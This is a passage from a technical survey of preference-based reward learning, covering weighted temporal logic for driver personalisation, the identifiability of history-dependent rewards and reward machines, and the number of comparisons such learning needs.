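The score, called robustness, is computed from margins. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, a distance of 5 metres has a margin of 3 and a distance of 1.5 metres has a margin of −0.5. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" takes the largest. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

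In a key-then-door example, a corridor has the key at 0 metres and the door at 4 metres, and being within 1 metre of either counts as reaching it. The agent's positions at four steps are 2, 0.5, 2 and 3.8 metres.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the key | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Best margin for the door from now on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.8 |

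The robustness is 0.5, the largest number in the last row. If the agent visits the same positions in reverse order, the robustness falls to −1 because the agent is never near the door after being near the key.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

Robustness ranks trajectories in a fixed way, but people differ in which parts of a rule they care about most. Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies each part's score by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) learn these weights from comparisons by searching for values that give the preferred trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible.

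Suppose a car must keep a minimum gap and obey a speed limit, and a drive's score is its smallest weighted margin. Drive A has margins of 4 metres and 1 km/h, and drive B has margins of 2 metres and 2 km/h. With both weights equal to 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2. If the weight on the gap falls to 0.2, the gap margin becomes the smallest for both drives, so A scores higher, with 0.8 against 0.4 for B.

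Suppose drive C violates the minimum gap by half a metre. Its score is negative whatever the weights are, because multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change the sign, so no set of comparisons can make the model rank C above A. If someone prefers C, the learner fails to fit that comparison and fits as many of the others as it can.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula, so someone must first write them correctly. A requirement to stop completely, with speed equal to 0, also needs special treatment because its margin can never be positive. Every legal drive would score at most 0, and all of them would tie. Karagulle and colleagues replace this condition with a yes-or-no test that contributes plus or minus infinity, so the other parts of the formula rank the legal drives.

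### Tests with drivers

In the 2023 study, eight people compared 50 pairs of simulated drives in each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the drives followed the rules. The researchers fitted each person's weights by trying 1,000 random sets, then tested them on held-out answers. The weighted formula predicted 77.0% of these answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, while a Bradley-Terry model using general features of the drives predicted 75.7% and 88.4%.

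The difference was much larger in a safety test based on one participant's answers. The test paired legal drives with illegal ones and checked which each model ranked higher. The weighted formula is guaranteed to rank the legal drive higher, and it did so every time. The Bradley-Terry model did so in 40% of pairs after training on legal drives alone, and in 87% after training on illegal drives as well. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, rose from 31% to 100%. Training on violations can thus teach an ordinary model to avoid them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid new ones.

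Fifty comparisons could overwhelm participants, so the next study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, selects the questions with the highest expected information. It assigns a probability to each of many possible sets of weights and uses the weighted score as the return in a Bradley-Terry model. With simulated answers, it needed a median of 10 questions, against about 25 when questions were chosen at random.

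Eleven people then used a driving simulator and answered at most 12 questions in each of two scenarios, crossings and overtaking. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of the answers to new questions. Agreement on new questions was 86% in cases where the learner's confidence in its weights was at least 99%.

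This is encouraging for so few questions, but each case had only three new ones, or 63 in total. All of them compared the drive the model ranked highest with another drive, so the answers show whether people preferred that drive but give little evidence of how well the model ranks the rest.

### What the weights can't express

The formula limits which rankings the weights can produce. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with two conditions joined by "and". Four trajectories range from a large margin on one condition to a large margin on the other. The weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings. None of the seven places both extremes above a compromise between them, so the formula cannot represent a person who dislikes compromises.

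Repeating the formula with "or" between the copies makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy gets its own weights. Repeating it with "and" doesn't help. Both repeated formulas accept exactly the same trajectories as the original. The simulator study similarly added comfort conditions that all reasonable drives satisfy, purely to obtain more weights.

Additional flexibility can also lead to overfitting. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaces random sampling with exact optimisation. It takes logarithms to turn products of weights into sums, and removes parts of the formula that cannot affect a trajectory's score. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good solvers.

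The researchers tested the new method on Formula 1 races at Monza, using the finishing order in place of human preferences. They learned the weights from three earlier races and used them to predict the 2025 order. Counting only drivers who finished, the new method ordered 92.9% of training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7% for random sampling. Its higher training accuracy brought no improvement on the 2025 race, where it scored 81.7% and random sampling scored 82.5%. With all drivers included, the new method did better on the 2025 race, scoring 85.3% against 78.8%. But when the researchers removed the condition on lap times from the formula, its accuracy on that race fell to 64.7%, despite 90.2% in training.

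### Formulas proposed by language models

The main practical obstacle is still that someone must write the formula by hand. Karagulle and colleagues suggest that language models could translate ordinary descriptions into formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes such a translator for signal temporal logic. It translates each proposed formula back into precise natural language so that the formula can be compared with the original intention and corrected. The paper also finds that this feedback no longer helps models above a certain level of capability.

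People can also correct a proposal by judging examples. Roy and Huang describe an earlier system by Gavran and colleagues that builds candidate formulas from one example trace and a description in words. It then asks users about behaviours on which the candidates differ. If the right formula is not among the candidates, the users' answers cannot select it.

Examples can reveal mistakes that a paraphrase hides. The formula ¬d U k might be paraphrased as "don't go to the door until you have the key", which sounds very close to the intended task. Asking the user whether getting the key alone is good enough exposes the difference, because the formula doesn't require going to the door.

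## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a history-dependent reward

A learner can rule out a formula like ¬d U k by asking one more question. Other ambiguities remain no matter how many comparisons people make, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same answers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which Markovian rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards give the same result when used, such as the same optimal policy.

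### Results for Markovian rewards

Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential as extra reward on entering the state and loses it on leaving. Over a full trajectory these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of the starting state. (States that end the episode have potential zero, and in a trajectory that never ends, discounting shrinks the last gain to zero.) If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount, so no comparison of full trajectories can reveal the change.

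The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data. A "Bradley-Terry" judge makes mistakes exactly as that model predicts, on a known scale, and a "noiseless" judge never makes mistakes. In every row, rewards for steps that can never happen also remain unknown.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
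| Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping as in the row above but one, the scale, and possibly more |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | The scale, and in some environments everything about single-step rewards except their order and signs |

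Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories determine the returns up to a constant added to all of them. The exact returns that Early and colleagues used as labels also give the value of that constant, but nothing more.

Comparisons of segments determine so much because the theorem allows segments of any length, including empty ones. If a judge prefers a one-step segment to an empty one 73.1% of the time, the reward for that step is 1. In practice the segments usually have equal lengths, so comparisons can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limiting segment length to future work.

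### Why mistakes are informative

As noted earlier, a judge whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model reveals the scale of the returns, while a perfect judge reveals only their order. The reason is that, under this model, the logarithm of the odds of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is the difference in returns:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = G(τ₁) − G(τ₂).

A perfect judge picks the better trajectory every time, whether the difference is 1 or 100.

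The size of the difference in reward matters when the agent can't be sure of the outcome. Suppose three trajectories are worth 0, 2 and 3, and the agent can either take the middle one for certain or gamble on a 50% chance of each of the other two. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take the certain 2. If the values are 0, 2 and 10, the gamble is worth 5 on average and the agent should take it. The order is the same in both cases, so a perfect judge gives the same answers and the learner can't tell which choice is right. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the best trajectory to the middle one 73.1% of the time in the first case and 99.97% of the time in the second.

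Key-then-door avoids the problem because it has only two values. Whatever they are, the agent should maximise its chance of getting the higher one. Knowing only the order of the values is also enough when the agent fully controls the outcome, since it can choose the best trajectory it can reach. With three or more values and random outcomes, a learner with a perfect judge needs another source of magnitudes, such as the true values that REMAP receives with its counterexamples.

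Questions about gambles are one such source. A judge who values three trajectories at 0, 2 and 3 is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best and a one-third chance of the worst. If the values are 0, 2 and 10, the judge is indifferent when the chance of the best is one-fifth. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless choices between gambles over full trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential.

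The information in a judge's mistakes depends on the assumed form of the noise. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two improvements to a language model's answer that people would choose almost every time: fixing an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model would treat both as equally large. They also note that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't reveal how often people would choose each answer. (A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, provided it recognises which pairs are similar.)

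Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 judgments from five people, who reported that these took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. The amounts clustered more tightly than the Bradley-Terry model implies. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favours the first model, which was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict, but the result suggests that choices alone had not conveyed the amounts.

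Letting judges answer "incomparable" adds another ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* models such judges with a separate reward for each objective. The probability of each answer depends only on the total difference across the objectives and on how unevenly it is spread among them. With two objectives, sufficiently varied comparisons leave open only which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, comparisons still determine the total but can't isolate, say, speed from safety and comfort, because infinitely many ways of mixing the objectives keep the total and the spread the same.

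### From states to histories

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover rewards that depend on single transitions. The following extension to histories is derived from the definitions and is not one of their results.

Let Hₜ be the history up to and including step t, and let r(Hₜ) be the reward for that step. As in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the return G is the sum of these rewards. Suppose rewards are not discounted, every episode has n steps, and the learner has unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories. The log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another give the difference between their returns, so the comparisons determine G up to an additive constant.

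Now suppose another reward r′ leads to the same answers. Its returns must then equal G + c for some constant c. Let Φ(Hₜ) be the total of r′ minus the total of r over the first t steps, with Φ = 0 before the first step. Then

r′(Hₜ) = r(Hₜ) + Φ(Hₜ) − Φ(Hₜ₋₁).

This is potential shaping again, except that the potential Φ depends on the history instead of the state. Φ equals c at the end of every full trajectory. Conversely, any Φ that starts at 0 and ends at the same value on every full trajectory leaves the comparisons unchanged, whatever values it takes in between.

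In two-step episodes of key-then-door, the potential after "k" can be any number. The table shows three choices, and the potential is zero everywhere else. Each cell gives the rewards for the two steps.

| Potential after "k" | "kd" | "ko" or "kk" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 5 | 5, −4 | 5, −5 |

All three give "kd" a return of 1 and the other strings a return of 0, so no comparison of two-step trajectories can distinguish the three.

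The freedom to divide the reward among the steps grows quickly with episode length. For ten-step episodes, the comparisons determine the values of the 59,049 full strings up to a constant, but the learner can choose any potential for each of the 29,523 shorter histories. A potential on states has only one value per state, so letting the reward depend on history also makes its division among the steps much more ambiguous.

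### Policies, interpretation and transfer

This ambiguity doesn't change which policies are optimal. After "k" in the table, going to the door earns 1, 0.5 or −4, and doing nothing earns 0, −0.5 or −5, so the door is better by 1 in each row. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general argument for potentials that depend on the states visited so far. Shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, the potential of the current history, so the best action doesn't change.

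They use this freedom to speed up learning. People name subgoals, and the potential rises by a fixed amount each time the agent reaches the next one. Across two navigation tasks and a robot picking task, agents trained this way learned faster than agents trained without shaping or with the other subgoal methods tested.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's state includes everything the potential depends on. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the potential depends on the entire history, the guarantee holds for a process whose states are histories but doesn't carry over to the original states. If an agent learns action values from its position alone, it mixes histories with different potentials, and the differences no longer cancel.

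Interpreting the rewards is less safe. Someone who reads the last row of the table would conclude that the judge loves keys and dislikes doors. Comparing two actions after the same history, including what follows each, is more reliable because the potential cancels. Single-step rewards support conclusions about what the judge likes only if the learner has fixed the potential by some convention, such as setting each step's reward to the change in the value of the trajectory so far.

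Transfer can fail for several reasons:

- **A different ending.** If the agent can stop after one step in the new environment, the last row pays it 5 for picking up the key and never collects the deposit. The comparisons of two-step trajectories did not rule this out.
- **A different discount factor.** Researchers commonly fit the reward to undiscounted sums and then train the policy with discounting. With γ = 0.9, "ko" earns 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 in the last row, so an agent that has no time to reach the door would still fetch the key.
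- **New histories.** The comparisons say nothing about sequences of events that could not happen in the original environment.

### Clips with a hidden beginning

For Markovian rewards, segment comparisons are the most informative data in the table. That result requires the judge and the model to assign the same value to a segment, and with a history-dependent reward they may not. For example, the segment "od" is worth 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent already had the key.

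Suppose half of the "od" clips begin with the key in the agent's hand, and the judge, having watched the whole episode, knows which ones. The judge compares them with "oo", which is always worth 0, and prefers "od" 73.1% of the time when the agent has the key and 50% of the time otherwise, or 61.6% overall. A model that starts every clip in the state "no key" can fit this only by giving a reward of about 0.47 for reaching the door without the key. The agent then has a reason to skip the key, and more clips of the same kind will only narrow the uncertainty around this incorrect value.

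A judge who sees only the clip has to guess what came before it, and the answers depend on that guess. Two judges who both understand the task correctly can therefore disagree. One who assumes that nobody would walk to a door without a key will reward going to the door, but one who assumes that the clip shows everything will not.

The simplest remedy is to compare full trajectories, but long ones are tiring to watch. To keep the clips short, researchers can instead run the model over the whole episode, so that it has the right hidden state when the clip begins, and tell the judge the relevant facts, such as "the agent already has the key". This works only if someone knows which facts are relevant. Researchers can also show two continuations of the same beginning, so that both clips share the same history, but the judge still has to know what that history was.

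Comparing unfinished trajectories can also help determine how the reward is split over steps. If a judge values "k" and "o" equally as they stand, the potentials after "k" and "o" must be equal. If "kd" is worth 1 more than "k", the final step must earn 1. Comparing all beginnings of trajectories would therefore determine every reward, apart from a constant added to the first step.

But the judge must value only what has happened so far. If someone prefers "k" to "o" because an agent with a key has better prospects, the learner will assign reward to the key itself. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices between segments fit regret better than partial return, which is a reason to expect judges to answer this way.

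### Which reward machine the data determine

The names of a reward machine's states carry no information. If we swap the names "key held" and "done" throughout the table of transitions, every trajectory earns the same rewards. With the starting state fixed, a machine with m states has (m − 1)! versions that differ only in their names. That makes two versions of the three-state key-then-door machine and six of a four-state machine. A machine may also contain duplicates, such as two "done" states that it alternates between. Learners usually remove these by looking for a minimal machine, which fits the data with the fewest states.

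Choosing a minimal machine can also determine how the return is divided among the steps. In ten-step episodes, a machine that gives a reward of 0.5 for the key must subtract it if the episode ends before the agent reaches the door, so it has to count the steps. The usual three-state machine can't count them, and with its states and transitions, only one set of rewards fits the comparisons, apart from a constant added to every step.

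In tasks that never end, discounting makes the count unnecessary. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.5 while the agent holds the key, a three-state machine can give a reward of 0.45 for picking up the key, −0.05 for each further step before the door, and 0.5 at the door. If the agent keeps the key forever, the discounted penalties add up to −0.45 and cancel the initial reward. This machine matches the original in its number of states and in the return it gives each infinite trajectory, so minimality can't distinguish them.

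A preference for small machines can also select the wrong machine if the data lack certain histories. Suppose the only route to the door passes the key, and the agent always picks up the key. In every trajectory that reaches the door, the agent then has the key, so a two-state machine that rewards the first visit to the door fits all possible comparisons. The learner will choose this machine because it is smaller than the correct one. In a building where the agent can reach the door before the key, it will ignore the key.

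### What an expert's behaviour determines

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's actions, leaves more of the reward undetermined than comparisons do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an expert who chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses every action. On a 16-cell grid with four actions, the reward has 64 unknown values. The expert's action probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so they supply only 48 independent numbers. The remaining 16 degrees of freedom correspond to an arbitrary potential with one value per cell.

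*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. Cao and colleagues also show that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees the expert act on the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

When the reward may also depend on the next state, comparisons of trajectories can distinguish rewards that an expert's behaviour cannot. Suppose a jump lands on grass or in mud with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either landing has the same average as a reward of 5 for grass and −3 for mud, so the expert jumps equally often under both. Someone comparing trajectories would prefer the landings on grass only under the second reward. The difference matters in a new environment where the jump always lands in mud, because jumping then earns 1 under the first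 reward and −3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions change, a reward inferred from the expert's behaviour could assign an action any expected reward.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, extends the problem to experts whose behaviour depends on history. It assumes that the learner sees the environment's states, the propositions and the expert's action probabilities, but not the rewards or the machine's states. As in the earlier method for raw trajectories, the learner collects pairs of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same cell. It uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine that sends the two histories of every pair to different states, then fits numerical rewards to that machine.

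They call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if an optimal expert would behave identically under both after every possible history. No amount of behaviour in that environment can distinguish such machines. Their main theorem gives a length of history that is always sufficient to find a machine policy-equivalent to the true one. If the environment has S states and the machine at most M, the learner needs the expert's action probabilities after all histories of up to

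S × M²

steps. To see why, run the true machine and a candidate side by side. There are at most S × M² combinations of environment state, true machine state and candidate state. A longer history must repeat a combination, so we can cut out the loop between the two occurrences without changing where the history ends. If the candidate wrongly merges two long histories, it therefore also wrongly merges two shorter ones.

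In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. In one task, an agent on a 16-cell grid patrols four rooms in a fixed order, which requires a four-state machine. The theorem's bound is 256 steps, but histories of six steps left only six solutions, each the true machine with its states renamed. In a nine-cell version with corridors between the rooms, the learner needed nine steps because the agent takes longer to reach every machine state.

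A block-stacking task shows a limit of learning from an expert's behaviour that more of the same data can't remove. The agent should build one stack and then another while avoiding a forbidden arrangement. Success gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while the forbidden arrangement gives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the agent's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The learner found a three-state machine that explains the behaviour, although the true machine has four states. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four, they found more than 1,000 solutions. They suggest using longer histories to recover the true machine, but an expert who acts identically after success and failure will never reveal which is which, whereas a single comparison between a successful trajectory and a failed one would.

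The learner can also work from a finite set of demonstrations by estimating the expert's action probabilities and keeping only pairs of histories whose estimates clearly differ. For a simulated robot arm that had to touch three targets in order, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were false even with a million demonstrations, and no machine satisfied every pair. When the solver instead satisfied as many pairs as possible, it found two machines, not counting copies with renamed states. The method also found a two-state machine that explained 200 short recordings of thirsty mice in a maze. The mice first headed for water, then explored or went home.

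*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the assumption that the learner knows the propositions. The same researchers prove that S × M² steps are again enough. On the patrol task, histories of nine steps left 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to rename the machine's states and the six ways to rename the propositions. The learner had correctly worked out which cells belong to the same room. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, 12 solutions remained, all renamings.

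The difficulty is the number of pairs. The nine-step patrol histories produced about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different machine states, and storing them took 24.8 GB. To reduce this number, the researchers start with shorter histories and collect many machines that fit them. They then look for pairs of longer histories that lead to different states in about half of these machines and to the same state in the rest. Checking the expert's behaviour after both histories can then eliminate many candidates at once. When 200 candidate machines were used to choose pairs, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the same 36 solutions by a depth of 13 steps. This search used about 292,000 pairs and 0.15 GB, and took about half as long. Both versions assume that the expert's exact action probabilities are known, even after histories that the expert would rarely produce.

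## How many comparisons a history-dependent reward needs

An arbitrary reward on ten-step strings of k, d and o has 59,049 free values, one per string. A learner can determine these values up to a constant only if every string appears in at least one comparison.

A three-state machine that outputs 0 or 1 takes far fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary assignment of 0s and 1s to the ten-step strings, which takes 59,049 bits. The machine's table has nine transitions with three possible targets each, and each state has one of two outputs. That allows 3⁹ × 2³ = 157,464 machines, some of which differ only in the names of their states, so specifying one takes at most 9 log₂ 3 + 3, or about 17.3 bits.

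Learning one of the 157,464 machines also takes fewer comparisons than learning an arbitrary reward. Suppose the answers contain no errors, the judge can declare ties, and the learner keeps every machine that agrees with all the answers. A machine that is wrong on at least 5% of random pairs has a probability of at most 0.95ᴺ of agreeing with the answers to N random comparisons. After 300 comparisons, the chance that the learner still keeps any such machine is at most about 3%. For an arbitrary reward, 300 comparisons involve at most 600 strings and give no information about the others.

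The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how much structure the reward has, not on history dependence as such. A Markovian reward can require more comparisons than a history-dependent one. In the office world, a Markovian reward that gives an unrelated number to each combination of cell and action has 432 free values. A small machine can also require many comparisons if it reads many propositions. With the office world's 256 possible sets of propositions, specifying a three-state machine takes up to 1,220 bits.

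The saving disappears if no small machine fits the judge's preferences. There are far fewer small machines than ways to assign 0s and 1s to the ten-step strings, so almost all assignments need a machine with more than 1,700 states. Writing down a machine that large takes about as many bits as listing the values.

### The cost of noise

A Bradley-Terry judge picks the better of two trajectories with probability 0.731 when their returns differ by 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely an average is to stray far from its expected value, the majority of n independent answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n × 0.231²). This bound falls below 5% at n = 29, but an exact calculation shows that 11 answers are enough.

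Identifying ties takes many more comparisons if the judge must always choose a winner. Exact automaton learning requires this information, so the learner has to infer ties from answers that split roughly evenly. If unequal returns are known to differ by at least 1, the learner can call a pair tied when the more common answer's share is closer to 50% than to 73.1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 139 repeats are then enough to classify one pair with 95% reliability.

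In the earlier key-then-door run, 16 comparisons with the empty string were enough when the teacher always answered correctly. With forced choices, getting all 16 right with 95% confidence takes 243 repeats of each comparison, or 3,888 answers in total. If returns could differ by as little as 0.1, a single comparison would take about 11,800 answers. No number of forced choices can prove that two returns are exactly equal.

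A learner can use fewer answers by fitting one model to all of them instead of settling each pair separately, because each answer then gives information about many strings. If returns differ by at most 1, a forced choice gives at most 0.16 bits, so getting 17.3 bits takes at least 108 answers. This is only a lower limit, but the 3,888 answers needed to settle the pairs separately are 36 times as many.

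### Theorems for rewards on whole trajectories

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) study learning from a fixed set of comparisons when the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory. Their algorithm keeps every candidate reward that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its smallest advantage over a reference under any of the remaining candidates, and picks the policy with the highest score.

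The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the reward class. For a finite list of candidates, this logarithm is at most the natural logarithm of the list's length, which is about 12 for the 157,464 machines. If returns are linear in d features of the trajectory, the logarithm is roughly proportional to d.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the trajectories of the policy the learner wants to match. Suppose the data consist of random ten-step strings and the target policy always produces "kdoooooooo". This string is 59,049 times as likely under the target policy as in the data. The coverage coefficient that Zhan and colleagues use is at most this ratio, and using a smaller class of rewards can lower the coefficient but not raise it.

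*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) assumes that the return is linear in d known features, which may describe the whole trajectory and need not be sums over steps. When the learner knows the environment's transitions, its total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order SHd√T, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and H is the length of a trajectory. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average shortfall therefore grows with d². *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) treats each trajectory as an option in a bandit problem and derives a lower bound that also grows in proportion to a dimension times √T.

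The key-then-door reward needs only one feature, which is 1 if a door follows a key. But whoever supplies that feature must already know most of what the learner is supposed to find out. If every string instead gets its own feature, the number of features, d, is 59,049.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) let the agent explore and collect comparisons as it learns. Their method is an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the judge. When the algorithm requests a trajectory's return, the method checks whether the candidate rewards that still fit the judge's answers give roughly the same value. The judge compares the trajectory with a fixed reference, several times, only if they don't. The number of comparisons depends on the class of rewards and the accuracy required, but not on how many trajectories the algorithm uses.

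They measure the class by its eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of trajectories each of which could still surprise a learner who knows the approximate values of those before it. This can be much larger than the number of bits needed to specify a reward. For example, if a lock opens for only one of the 1,024 ten-step sequences of two actions, specifying that sequence takes 10 bits. But each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so a learner may need 1,023 attempts to identify the right one.

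Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that if a trajectory of H steps counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2ᴴ labelled trajectories. This holds even when transitions are deterministic and the data cover each single step well. They also identify conditions under which a polynomial number is enough, based on how much information about the individual steps the combined outcome preserves.

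A two-state machine can represent the lock only if its propositions already indicate whether each action is right. The figure of 17.3 bits for key-then-door similarly depends on already being able to recognise keys and doors.

### The range of returns

When two trajectories differ greatly in return, it is easy to judge which is better but hard to measure by how much. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the better trajectory in 99.988% of comparisons when the returns differ by 9 and in 99.995% when they differ by 10, so telling these two differences apart takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

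In the theorems, this appears as the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.197 at a difference of 1 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the number of comparisons for additive rewards that are linear in d features per step. The bound is polynomial in trajectory length and grows with d², 1/ε² (where ε is the acceptable shortfall) and κ², where κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope. κ is about 5 for returns between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 for returns between 0 and 10.

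This is a worst case over all rewards in the class. A learner that compares trajectories of similar value stays on the steep part of the curve and can add up the differences. For example, ten comparisons between neighbouring returns can measure the difference between a return of 0 and a return of 10, although each comparison has to be repeated.

### Labels on outcomes and labels on steps

Asking people to label every step would seem to give the learner much more information than one label per trajectory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain assumptions it reduces the number of trajectories by at most a factor polynomial in their length:

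- The return is a sum of rewards for single state-action pairs, and the learner's list of candidates includes the true reward.
- The policy that collected the data chose its actions from the current state alone.
- The data cover the state-action pairs that matter. At each step, the new policy visits any pair at most C times as often as the data do.

The learner splits the data in half. On one half, it finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the labels, by least squares. It writes those rewards into the other half and runs any ordinary algorithm for learning from recorded data. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the learned reward misjudges a policy's value by at most about

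H^(3/2) √(C ln(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| the number of candidate rewards and δ the chance of failure.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors on single steps might cancel in the data but not under the new policy. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, with total errors p₁ and p₂, and two routes lead away from it, with total errors q₁ and q₂. A policy without memory produces all four combinations. The errors cancel in all four only if p₁ = p₂ and q₁ = q₂ = −p₁.

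The error accumulated by the time a trajectory reaches a state must therefore be nearly the same along every common route. It then acts like a potential and leaves the total unchanged. States where this fails must be rare in the data, or the learned reward would fit the labels badly. The new policy visits these states at most C times as often as they appear in the data, so the errors also cancel on most of its trajectories.

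The argument can fail when the data come from a policy with memory. Suppose an agent takes action a or b in each of two steps, and the data contain only "ab" and "ba". Each action appears half the time at each step, so C is at most 2. But the labels give only r₁(a) + r₂(b) and r₁(b) + r₂(a), which don't determine the value of "aa". A memoryless agent with the same action frequencies would produce "aa" a quarter of the time.

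Such differences in assumptions matter when comparing this theorem with earlier work. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues as showing that learning from recorded comparisons requires data that cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that are not sums of per-step rewards, and the trajectories they compare can come from any distribution.

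Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to Bradley-Terry comparisons. The error bound gains a factor of V exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return. They attribute the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model, not to their proof.

Ren and Xie later found the exact power of H. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, learning from one label per trajectory takes on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the trajectory length multiplies this number by 16 if ε stays fixed, or by 4 if ε is a fixed share of the highest possible return. Their matching lower bound uses an example with two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra trajectories are needed because each label combines H rewards. Learning from comparisons has the same leading dependence on H and C.

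An agent that collects its own data can also learn from outcomes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes if some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies under consideration, and proves the same kind of guarantee for comparisons. Without such coverage, learning from one label per episode can take exponentially more episodes than learning from a label on each step. In one family of two-step problems with d-dimensional rewards, about d²/ε² episodes are enough with a label on each step, but the number grows exponentially with d with one label per episode.

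### Step labels from outcomes

A program can also estimate labels for steps without asking people, by continuing from each step with a reference policy and recording how the episodes end. It can use these outcomes to estimate either an action's Q-value or its advantage. The Q-value is the expected return from taking the action and then following the reference policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected return from following the reference policy straight away. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding the agent with advantages preserves the optimal policy, but rewarding it with Q-values may not.

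Suppose the agent has the key, two steps remain, and the reference policy picks k, d or o at random. Going to the door now has a Q-value of 1, and the last step then has a Q-value of 0. Waiting for one step has a Q-value of 1/3, and going to the door afterwards has a Q-value of 1. An agent rewarded with Q-values therefore prefers to wait, because waiting totals 4/3 and going now totals 1. The total for waiting counts part of the door's value twice. With advantages as rewards, both plans total 4/9, and they should tie because both have a return of 1.

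If there is also a 10% chance that the episode ends after the first step, waiting still has a Q-value of 1.2, so the agent waits even though its true expected return falls from 1 to 0.9.

### When the state is the whole prefix

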